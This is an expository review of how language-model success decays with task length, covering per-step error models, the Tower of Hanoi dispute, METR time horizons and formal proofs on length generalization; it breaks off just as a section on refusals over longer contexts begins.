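A model with a per-step accuracy of $p = 0.99$ has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At $p = 0.999$, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. An accuracy gain of less than one percentage point per step therefore lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this relationship to argue that short-task benchmarks understate progress.

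Suppose a model trained on sums of up to 40 digits writes each digit with 0.999 accuracy. The table compares its exact-match scores if that accuracy holds at every length with its scores if accuracy drops to 0.95 after the fortieth digit.

| Digits | 0.999 throughout | 0.95 after the 40th digit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 98% |
| 40 | 96% | 96% |
| 50 | 95% | 58% |
| 60 | 94% | 34% |
| 100 | 90% | 4% |

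Only the right-hand column has a break at the edge of the training range. Exact-match scoring exaggerates that break but did not create it, since accuracy per digit also fell there, though by only about five percentage points.

If the error rate per step is constant, a plot of the score against the number of steps cannot stay nearly flat for a long stretch and then drop sharply. Each step removes the same fraction of the runs that are still correct, so the largest losses in percentage points come first. The logarithm of the score falls in a straight line, so an evaluator can check whether the error rate is changing by looking for a bend in that line.

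Scores can stay high for a while and then fall quickly even if nothing changes abruptly at any length. Suppose the error rate per step grows in proportion to problem length, from 0.1% on problems of 100 steps to 0.5% on problems of 500. Success is then about 90% at 100 steps, 67% at 200, 41% at 300 and 8% at 500.

Accumulated error cannot explain why accuracy fell so sharply at six digits in Jelassi and colleagues' addition models. A model that gets 99% of five-digit sums right should get nearly 99% of six-digit sums right if its accuracy per digit stays the same. The measured scores of 1.8% to 3.1% correspond to an accuracy of only about 56% to 61% per digit, assuming seven-digit answers with errors spread evenly. A steady error rate fits some other results better. Most of the failed 100-digit sums in Zhou, Alon and colleagues' study had a single wrong digit, and the accuracy of Detkov and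 Thomson's models decayed geometrically with proof depth.

The best-known argument about scoring concerns model size rather than problem length. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many sudden gains in larger models came from the choice of score, and that scores with partial credit showed gradual improvement. If accuracy per token rises from 50% to 90% to 99% as models grow, exact-match accuracy on a ten-token answer rises from 0.1% to 35% to 90%. The argument does not explain the clusters of good and bad training runs that Zhao, Qin and colleagues found.

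### Error rates that change during a task

The formula assumes a constant $p$, but accuracy often falls on long tasks. Sinha and colleagues studied this with a task that required no planning. The prompt contained a dictionary that mapped five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect at the first turn. Without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

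Accuracy at individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so the length of the input caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they also made more mistakes when the history contained errors. The researchers suggest that models learn in training to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to contain more.

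This effect cannot lower an exact-match score, because the first mistake already makes the run a failure. But it does affect how badly a failed run turns out. An agent that could have recovered from one mistake may instead keep making more, and a pass-or-fail score would not show the difference.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this weakness, even when every earlier answer in their history was wrong. Reasoning also let models carry out many more steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues searched for the largest number of words whose values each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while large models that answered directly could not get beyond six. At a constant error rate, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps. (A model can add numbers in any order, so this is easier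 than a chain in which each step depends on the one before.)

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) compared shapes of decline in nine models, mostly small or old by current standards, on four tasks. Geometric decay, which a constant error rate produces, fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. A threshold or cliff fitted better in the other eight.

In one task, an agent had to follow a hidden chain, looking up each item to learn where to go next. If the error rate per step is constant, doubling the number of steps squares the success rate, so the success rate at 8 steps can be used to predict the rate at 16.

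| Model | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | Forecast for 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |

The first three models did worse than forecast at 16 steps, and GPT-4o-mini had already dropped sharply between 4 and 8 steps. Each percentage appears to come from 15 runs, so chance could explain DeepSeek-V3's shortfall but is unlikely to explain a fall from 87% to 13%. On this task, some models declined much more steeply than a constant error rate would produce, despite the paper's general conclusion that success follows a geometric law.

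Mittal's broader projections are less reliable. The paper forecasts 42% success at 8 steps from an average per-step reliability of 0.61, but $0.61^8$ is about 2%. Its advice about context also partly conflicts with the findings of Sinha and colleagues, who reduced the effect of past errors by removing earlier turns from the input. In Mittal's tasks, shortening the history made the decline steeper, perhaps because the models lost information they still needed.

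*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also reports geometric decay in five older models, but treats $p^n$ as an optimistic estimate. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, similarly calls independent error a useful null model, a baseline to test against rather than a confirmed law.

The survey describes a simulation in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a long time. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly off course and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly related to how full the model's context was. An average over all the runs would hide this split. Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot yet reliably predict what triggers these breakdowns.

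### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In 2025, researchers disagreed publicly about whether a cliff in reasoning models was real or came from the way the test was set up. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), used four puzzles to test models that write long scratchpads before answering. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third peg. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with $N$ disks takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves.

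On every puzzle, accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then dropped to almost zero, at a size that depended on the model. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. The models began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255. Near the point of collapse, they also began writing shorter scratchpads, although most were well below their output limits. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help.

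Some of the apparent abruptness comes from counting disks instead of moves, because each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. With a constant accuracy of 0.999 per move, a model would solve 97% of puzzles with 5 disks, 77% with 8, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12. A graph of these scores against the number of disks would look like a cliff, even though the error rate per move never changed.

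*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) raised other objections. At about 10 tokens per move, an output limit of 64,000 tokens fits the full list of moves for only 12 or 13 disks, so no model could have listed the solution to a larger puzzle. Some models stopped on purpose, and one wrote that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river with restrictions on who may be left together. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, but the study counted every answer to these versions as a failure.

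Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models did this with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens, whereas listing all 32,767 moves would have taken more than 300,000. There were too few trials for a firm statistical result. Writing the program is also a different skill from listing the moves, because a model may know a standard program for the puzzle and still make mistakes when it works through the moves itself.

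Shojaee and colleagues then revised their paper to leave out Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. The models still collapsed on smaller puzzles. Lawsen accepts that most models collapsed before nine disks, while still far below the token limit, and suggests that they stopped too early. But listing the moves for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and in the failed attempts the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255.

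A constant error rate does not fit these figures well either. If half of the attempts had gone wrong by move 40, the same error rate would leave only 58% correct after 31 moves, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect at that length. The published figures are approximate, but they suggest that models make more errors per move on larger puzzles, and make them early in the solution. In one comparison, the same model made over 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12.

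The number of moves also predicted failure poorly across puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves, although it could make 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and therefore in the training data. If so, the failures would resemble those of small models outside their training range, but outsiders cannot check how rare the puzzles were in the training data.

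Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, located the errors more exactly using newer models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 at their low reasoning settings. They supplied the solution method and had the model make each move in a separate prompt. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at any step. In Checkers Jumping, where two sets of pieces swap places along a line, most moves were almost always right, but on larger boards the models got a few moves wrong more than half the time.

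When accuracy differs between steps, the probability of a perfect run is the product of the separate accuracies:

$$P(n) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

If the model gets one step right only 10% of the time, its chance of getting every step right is at most 10%, however good the other steps are. A larger puzzle could therefore make accuracy collapse suddenly by adding one position that the model consistently gets wrong, even though the average error rate across all steps would hardly change. The positions with low accuracy also differed greatly between models, so they were probably not just the hardest parts of the puzzle.

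This matters for repairs as well as for measurement. If a model makes independent errors 8% of the time, taking the majority answer from three attempts reduces the rate to about 2%. If it usually makes the same mistake, the majority answer will usually be wrong, however many votes are taken. With 13 pieces on each side, o4-mini never solved Checkers Jumping when it voted on one move at a time. Pushkin and Abbé then had it look several moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed, and combined the overlapping predictions. With this method, it succeeded in 76% of runs. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 80% of runs with 17 pieces on each side, which takes 323 moves.

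Reports on newer models working without such a procedure are mixed. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) finds that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro can solve its block-stacking problems. Gemini 3.0 Pro's reasoning grew in proportion to the length of the plan, unlike that of the models that wrote less near their point of collapse. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles, and still reports a sharp collapse in the Tower of Hanoi once the solution becomes too long for a model to keep track of the disks. Newer models can therefore solve larger versions of some puzzles, but it is not settled whether the collapse disappears or only moves to still larger ones.

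### Time horizons of large agents

Puzzles are a narrow test of systems that developers use for programming and research. METR, a research organization, instead measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a smooth curve to each agent's results and reports the task lengths at which the curve predicts 50% and 80% success. The ratio between these two lengths roughly indicates how abruptly success declines as tasks get longer.

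Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. The 50% horizon, $T_{50}$, is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance, and the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Its 80% horizon is $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5 \approx 0.322$ times its 50% horizon. If every task instead had a sharp cliff at the same length, the two horizons would nearly be equal.

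Ord found that this model fitted the early METR data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable number. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study, reports that the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The gap was much larger for Claude Opus 4.5, which was tested later on the same older suite. Its horizons were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

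| Case | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| Sharp cliff at the same length for every task | About 1 |
| Constant failure rate | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9 |
| Models in METR's original study | 4 to 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.7 |

Claude Opus 4.5's success rate therefore declined much more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict, with no single cliff. In a statement quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, METR attributes the gap to a flatter curve, because the model did comparatively well on longer tasks.

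However, averaging over different kinds of task can flatten the curve even when each kind has a cliff. Suppose there are ten kinds of task, and an agent always succeeds at each kind up to a certain length and always fails beyond it. If that limit is 27 minutes for two kinds, 4 hours 49 minutes for three more, and longer for the rest, the agent's average success rate is 80% just past 27 minutes and 50% just past 4 hours 49 minutes. The ratio between those lengths is about 11. The measured ratio therefore rules out a cliff at one length shared by all tasks, but not cliffs at different lengths for different kinds of task.

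METR's tasks are varied enough for this to matter. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes a suite of only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, and warns that the results depend strongly on which types of task happen to be common at a given length. A smooth curve fitted to so few tasks would also blur a sudden drop. Repeating the check on the strongest recent models may not help much, because METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

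The same problem affects claims about whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it works through a task. Ord noted in 2025 that a mix of tasks with different constant failure rates could look like tasks with a falling rate. The agent fails most of the hard tasks at short lengths, so its successes at longer lengths come mainly from easy ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Ord had nevertheless concluded that failure rates probably do fall during a task.

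Zhao proves that METR's curves cannot establish this. They have the form

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets the steepness. The ratio of the two horizons is then $4^{1/\beta}$. Whenever that ratio is at least 4, tasks with constant but different failure rates could have produced exactly the same curve. So could tasks in which the failure rate rises as the agent goes on. Claude Opus 4.5's curve, with a ratio near 11, is therefore compatible with agents that become less reliable during each task.

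When an agent runs the same task several times, it usually gets the same outcome each time, which would happen less often if luck caused most failures. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected from independent chance. An agent's success therefore depends heavily on the particular task, as well as on its length.

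Zhao uses repeated runs to test whether an agent's failure rate stays constant during a task. If it does, the agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as to succeed once at a two-hour version of it. If the rate rises during the task, two one-hour successes are more likely than one two-hour success, because the second hour of a long task is riskier than the first.

In METR's data, there was no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the older data release, comparisons between separate batches of runs all pointed to a rising rate. In the newer release, the same comparison pointed to a rising rate for only three of five models, and Zhao found no evidence of a rising rate in a broader comparison of ten models that used only tasks people had been timed on.

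These results depend on several assumptions that cannot be checked with the data. An apparent rise could also mean that difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time a person needs. Comparing the same task at two lengths would help separate these explanations, but METR's data do not include such comparisons. Zhao proposes giving agents progressively longer portions of one task and repeating each several times, much as researchers test small models on sums of increasing length.

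## What proofs say about extrapolation and about testing up to a fixed length

Every experiment stops at some length and cannot show whether a model stays correct on longer inputs, but a proof can cover all lengths. Researchers have used proofs to work out which tasks transformers can extrapolate on, and how long the training or test examples must be before success on them guarantees success on everything longer. To get such general results, they assume idealized training, and some results describe only the worst case.

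### The short-program conjecture

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou and colleagues proposed that a transformer is likely to extrapolate on a task if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. RASP-L is a programming language they designed to match what transformers compute easily. Each line of a program needs at most one transformer layer, and the language has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A program can compare two positions in the input or step to a neighbouring one, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

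The conjecture applies when a single transformer can solve the task at all lengths, the solution has a simple RASP-L program, and the training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits it but fails on other inputs. Models trained to count on sequences of only one length, for example, did not extrapolate at all.

Copying meets the conjecture's condition for some strings but not others. If every token is different, as in "a c d b", a program can find the latest output token in the original string and write the token that comes after it. This works at any length, and models trained on strings of up to 40 tokens copied 50-token strings perfectly. The method fails on a string with only two kinds of token, such as "a b a a b", because "a" is sometimes followed by "b" and sometimes by another "a". The model has to keep track of its exact position, which RASP-L doesn't allow, and models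 trained on such strings failed on longer ones.

Zhou and colleagues presented the conjecture as a way to predict results. They did not claim that transformers learn these exact programs, and they did not expect perfect answers at unlimited lengths.

A later test did not support the conjecture. For a University of Washington master's thesis, *Beyond Memorization*, Cheng (2025) generated 1,382 tasks from short RASP-L programs and trained transformers on 137 of them. Accuracy was almost perfect within the training range, but exact-match accuracy outside it was close to zero. In about 13% of cases, the models produced the right content but did not stop in the right place. One task was to name the most common symbol in a string. Models that had to give the answer once scored 92% on strings of 91 to 100 symbols. Models that had to repeat the answer once for every input symbol scored 0%, but they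 scored 90% when Cheng supplied the correct output length. Most of the other failures remained unexplained.

The thesis tests a slightly different claim from the conjecture. The conjecture requires a short program for choosing the next token, while Cheng's programs turn a whole input into a whole output of the same length. Copying a string of 0s and 1s needs no operations in Cheng's format, but writing the copy token by token is one of the tasks that Zhou and colleagues had classed as hard. Cheng is also inconsistent about the training range, giving it as 21 to 30 symbols in the chapter on the experiments but describing strings of that length in the discussion chapter as unfamiliar ones on which the models failed. The thesis is therefore weak evidence against the conjecture. The original evidence for the conjecture was narrow too, since it came mainly from seven tasks that Zhou and colleagues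 had picked by hand.

### C-RASP and idealized training

RASP-L had no complete formal definition, so it was hard to prove that a task had no RASP-L program. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a more precise language, C-RASP. At each position in a string, a C-RASP program can count how many positions so far meet some condition. It can add, subtract and compare these counts, and it accepts or rejects the string based on a comparison at the last position.

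The following program checks whether brackets balance.

| Symbol | ( | ( | ) | ) | ( | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Positions so far with more closing than opening brackets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program accepts the string if, at the end, the first two counts are equal and the third is zero. It rejects "( ) ) (", where the totals match but a bracket closes too early. The third count depends on a comparison between the other two, so the program has a depth of two.

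Huang and colleagues then described an idealized form of training that produces a series of transformers for longer and longer inputs. The transformer for inputs of up to $n$ tokens must give the right output on every input of up to $n/2$ tokens. From all the transformers that meet this requirement, the procedure picks one with almost the lowest possible complexity. Complexity increases with the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and the strength of attention between distant positions.

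They proved that if a C-RASP program solves the task, there is some length $N_0$ beyond which every transformer in the series is correct on all inputs it can take, including those twice as long as its training examples. The complexity limit leaves only a finite number of algorithms the transformers could be using. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, and the training data rule it out once they reach that length, so eventually only correct algorithms are left.

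Huang and colleagues proved that transformers that copy arbitrary strings or do addition must become more complex as the input gets longer. They divide a string into two halves. In a transformer of limited complexity, all the information about the first half that is used to process the second fits into a short message, and doubling the string's length adds only a fixed number of bits to that message. But checking that the second half is an exact copy of the first requires every symbol of the first half, so doubling the length doubles the information required. The proof does not show that a transformer of limited complexity must fail at any particular length.

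Huang and colleagues tested the theory on 17 simple formal languages, training transformers to predict which symbols could come next. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four had none. They trained the transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. As the theory predicted, the transformers extrapolated on the 13 languages and failed on the other four. Those four included a simplified version of the memory task on which Liu and colleagues had found scattered errors. Huang and colleagues chose their training settings partly by accuracy at lengths up to 100, so only the results on longer strings are an independent test.

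The theorem gives no estimate of $N_0$. Real training also covers only a small share of the possible inputs and does not search for the least complex model that fits them. Later work extends C-RASP to vocabularies that grow with the inputs, but according to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), its guarantees still depend on idealized learning.

### Sensitivity

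A solution may exist that training never finds. Researchers have built transformers by hand that compute parity, for example, but the transformers that people train on parity usually fail on longer strings. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this through sensitivity, which measures how often changing one symbol of the input changes the answer. For a yes-or-no function $f$ on strings of $n$ 0s and 1s, the average sensitivity is

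$$\mathrm{as}_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{x} \#\{\, i : f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i}) \,\}$$

Here $x$ runs over all $2^n$ strings, and $x^{\oplus i}$ is the string $x$ with symbol $i$ flipped. The formula gives the average number of symbols per string that would change the answer if flipped.

With three symbols, the average sensitivity of parity is 3, because flipping any symbol changes the answer. For a majority vote, it is 1.5. No single flip changes the result in the two unanimous strings. In each of the other six, flipping either of the two majority symbols changes it, which gives 12 such flips across the eight strings. The gap between parity and majority widens as strings get longer.

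| Symbols in the string | Average sensitivity of parity | Average sensitivity of majority |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 25 | 4.0 |
| 101 | 101 | 8.0 |
| 401 | 401 | 16.0 |

Parity's sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length. Majority's grows roughly with the square root of the length, so a typical symbol affects the majority less as the input gets longer.

Hahn and Rofin proved that a transformer computing a highly sensitive function is fragile. If someone changes its weights by a tiny random amount, its answers change substantially on inputs that are long enough. For a wide transformer whose outputs are $+1$ or $-1$, the average squared change on very long inputs is at least about

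$$\frac{\mathrm{as}_n(f)}{n}$$

For parity this equals 1, which is also the error of a model that always outputs 0. For majority it approaches zero as the strings get longer, so the theorem gives no reason to expect fragility.

Ordinary training never reaches a solution exactly. A parity model could therefore be perfect on short strings and fail on long ones, even if its learned weights are extremely close to a solution that works at every length. The theorem doesn't show at what length the failure begins or how quickly accuracy falls.

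Hahn and Rofin also measured fragility in trained models on strings of 4 to 30 symbols. For parity, fragility increased steadily with length. For majority and two even less sensitive functions, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly changed. In models that wrote out the running parity after each symbol, fragility stayed low even at about 300 symbols, because each step depends only on the previous result and one new symbol.

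In another experiment, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on random functions of ten-symbol strings, showing them the answers for 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. When the trained models filled in the remaining answers, the resulting functions were less sensitive than the original ones, and the difference was greatest with the fewest examples. Transformers therefore seem to learn functions that depend less on individual symbols. This can help or harm generalization, depending on the task, and they warn that their results do not by themselves have implications for real-world use.

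Their proofs cover transformers that give a single answer and in which every position can see the whole input, whereas chatbots read and write from left to right. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) lists other tasks whose sensitivity, like parity's, grows in proportion to length, including multiplication, finding a median, and deciding whether two points in a network are connected.

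### How long the tests must be

Huang and colleagues proved that every C-RASP task has a sufficient training length, but a developer would need to know that length. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues ask whether anyone could calculate it in advance.

They give the developer every advantage. Suppose the developer knows that the correct rule is a C-RASP program of at most a certain size, where size means the number of symbols in the program, with numbers written in binary. There are only finitely many such programs. The developer sees the correct answer for every string up to length $N$ and eliminates each program that gets any of them wrong. If $N$ is large enough, the only programs left are ones that always give the same answers as the correct rule. The smallest sufficient length for programs of size up to $c$ is

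$$N(c) = \max_{P,\,Q}\; \min\{\, |w| : P \text{ and } Q \text{ disagree on the string } w \,\}$$

where $P$ and $Q$ range over all pairs of programs of that size that disagree on at least one string.

For each size, $N(c)$ is finite. But Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can calculate it, or even an upper bound on it, for every size. This is true even for programs of depth two, like the one for brackets.

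The proof uses equations with whole-number solutions. A C-RASP program can check that a string represents a correct multiplication. For example, this string represents 2 × 3 = 6:

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

It contains two x's, three y's and six z's. The capital letters help the program check that every block has the right size. At each y, the program checks that the number of z's so far minus the number of Z's equals the number of x's. At each Y, it checks that the numbers of z's and Z's are equal. Joining such pieces gives a program that accepts only strings that represent solutions to a given equation, so if the equation has no solution, the program accepts nothing.

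If someone could calculate a sufficient length for programs of this size, they could run the program on every string up to that length. If it accepted none of them, it would be equivalent to a program that never accepts, so the equation would have no solution. This would be a method for deciding whether any such equation has a solution. Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no such method exists, so nobody can calculate the sufficient length.

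The result also applies to transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention, because these can compute exactly what C-RASP programs can. Real computers round inside attention too, and transformers that round everywhere can count only up to some limit. Yang and colleagues found a sufficient length for these transformers that a developer can calculate. It grows exponentially with the size of the model, and in the worst case no shorter length is enough.

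One example of this worst case is the rule "accept if the string contains at least 1,024 a's". The number 1,024 has only 11 binary digits, and each further digit doubles the range of thresholds a program can use, so a very short program can have a very high threshold. This rule gives the same answer as "never accept" on every string shorter than 1,024 symbols, so a developer who tested all of those strings could not tell which rule a model had learned. The two rules disagree on a string of 1,024 a's. A preference for simple programs would favour "never accept", which would be wrong if the other rule were correct.

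This is a worst case over all programs of a given size, and many pairs of rules are much easier to tell apart. For example, "at least three a's" and "never accept" give different answers on a string of three symbols. An earlier paper, *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025), found that a sufficient length can be calculated for programs of depth one and for some of depth two. For majority, the sufficient length at depth one grows only with the square of the largest number in the program. The later proof is consistent with these results because the earlier paper's depth-two programs could not use fixed limits such as "at most four more a's than b's". The proofs don't show that ordinary training tends to produce a rule with a distant threshold.

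The non-computability result concerns correctness at every length, with no upper limit. Any deployed model has a maximum input length, so in principle testing every input up to that length would be enough. In practice, there are too many inputs to test. Even with only two symbols, there are about $10^{308}$ strings of length 1,024.

### The number of examples

A developer can test only a sample of inputs, so Henry and colleagues asked how many examples a model needs as well as how long they should be. They studied transformers that round every number and have no position encoding, and proved that if two such models agree on every string up to a certain length $C$, they agree on all strings. This is because the internal state of such a model can go through only a limited sequence of changes as it reads a string, and can never return to an earlier state. Strings of up to length $C$ are long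 enough to show every change that matters.

They then considered a model that fits $N$ random training strings of up to $K$ symbols. With high probability, its error rate on random strings from any range extending to $K$ or beyond is at most

$$\frac{s}{s-1} \cdot \frac{B}{N\,a_C(K)}$$

Here $s$ is the number of different symbols, $B$ depends on the sizes of the models and the desired confidence, and $a_C(K)$ is the chance of at least $C$ successes in $K$ attempts when each succeeds with probability $1/s$. When $s = 2$ and $C = 1{,}024$, $a_C(K)$ is the chance that a random string of length $K$ contains at least 1,024 a's, the event that distinguishes the two rules in the earlier example.

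| Length of random string | Chance of at least 1,024 a's |
|---|---|
| 1,023 | 0 |
| 1,024 | About 1 in $10^{308}$ |
| 1,950 | 1.4% |
| 2,000 | 15% |
| 2,048 | 51% |
| 2,100 | 88% |

There is no guarantee below length $C$, and at length $C$ the guarantee requires an impossible number of examples. Lengthening the strings by only 5%, from 1,950 to 2,048 symbols, reduces the required number by a factor of about 36. Beyond about 2,100 symbols, extra length helps little, and adding examples helps more.

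Henry and colleagues also proved that if the training strings are long enough and the model is wrong on at most 1% of them, it will be wrong on fewer than 3% of random strings from any longer range. With a two-symbol alphabet and a $C$ of 1,024, "long enough" means about 2,250 symbols. When these conditions hold, average accuracy on random strings cannot collapse at some greater length, although the model could still fail on rare strings.

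Language models are far from meeting the conditions for this guarantee. The required length grows in proportion to the number of different symbols, so with the same $C$, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would require training texts of more than 50 million tokens. $C$ can also grow exponentially with the size of the model. Real text is also very different from random strings, though Henry and colleagues can adapt the theorem to other kinds of data if the data include enough long examples.

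### Seven theories compared with experiments

C-RASP and sensitivity are two of several theories about what transformers can do. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared seven theories in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. They worked out which tasks each theory predicts will be easy or hard, then ran three experiments. One trained small transformers on tasks and tested them on new examples of the same size. Another trained small transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on inputs of size up to 256. The third tested five large language models with written reasoning switched off.

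The table shows how often each theory's predictions were right. The last row is a simple baseline calculated from the same results.

| Theory | Main idea | Same size | Larger inputs | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each attention head picks out one earlier token | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC⁰ | Circuits with a fixed number of layers | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
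| TC⁰ | The same circuits, with weighted votes | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | Counting earlier positions | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC | Many computers exchanging short messages | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | Little information passes from earlier to later text | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | Sensitive functions are hard to learn | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
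| Always predict "hard" | | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

No theory fitted all the results. Among the theories that covered every task, C-RASP did best, and it clearly beat the baseline for small transformers. On larger inputs, the Star-free theory did only as well as always predicting failure, and four others did worse. For large language models, no theory beat the baseline.

The seven theories predicted difficulty more reliably than ease. On larger inputs, 27 of their 34 predictions that a task would be hard were right, compared with only 33 of their 68 predictions that a task would be easy. A prediction of ease often means only that someone has designed a transformer that could solve the task, and training may never produce that transformer. For TC⁰, it means only that nobody has ruled out such a transformer.

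The test for larger inputs was also generous. Altabaa and colleagues tried 27 combinations of model size and position encoding, with five random seeds for each. They counted a task as easy if any one of these models scored above 90%, after adjusting for guessing, at every size up to 256. Brackets with no limit on nesting depth counted as easy even though only one seed of one design succeeded.

Some wrong predictions show what the theories leave out. Theories in which each attention head can pick out only one token wrongly predicted that majority would be hard, because they do not allow a model to average over the whole input. C-RASP wrongly predicted difficulty on a task in which the model has to find an earlier copy of the current symbol and report what came after it. The basic form of C-RASP tested here can count earlier positions but cannot search them for a matching symbol. (Huang and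 colleagues' extended form, which can also refer to the previous position, can express some versions of this task.)

A correct prediction can also rest on the wrong explanation. Several theories predicted failure on parity because, in their models of a transformer, no solution exists. In the experiment, the transformers could not even fit their training data, reaching only 50% to 59% accuracy on 65,536 training examples of size 8. Altabaa and colleagues therefore think training was the obstacle, which is closer to Hahn and Rofin's explanation.

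Without written reasoning, the large language models succeeded reliably only on tasks that involved checking whether a particular item was present, and they failed on long majority votes that small transformers had learned. When Altabaa and colleagues let GPT-5 reason before answering, it solved most of the tasks up to size 128, except nested brackets, binary addition and one task that combined several lookups. The seven theories describe a transformer that answers in a single pass, so their predictions of difficulty do not directly apply to models that write out intermediate steps.

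## How refusals and assigned goals hold up over longer contexts, conversations and tasks

The experiments and proofs described so far concern whether a model's answers are correct. Since 2025, several research groups have used similar methods to study behaviour that reflects a model's values. They lengthen the text a model has read, its conversation or its task, and check whether its behaviour changes. All of them tested models that others had trained, so a sudden drop in their results does not necessarily mark the limit of the lengths seen in training.

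### Refusals in longer contexts

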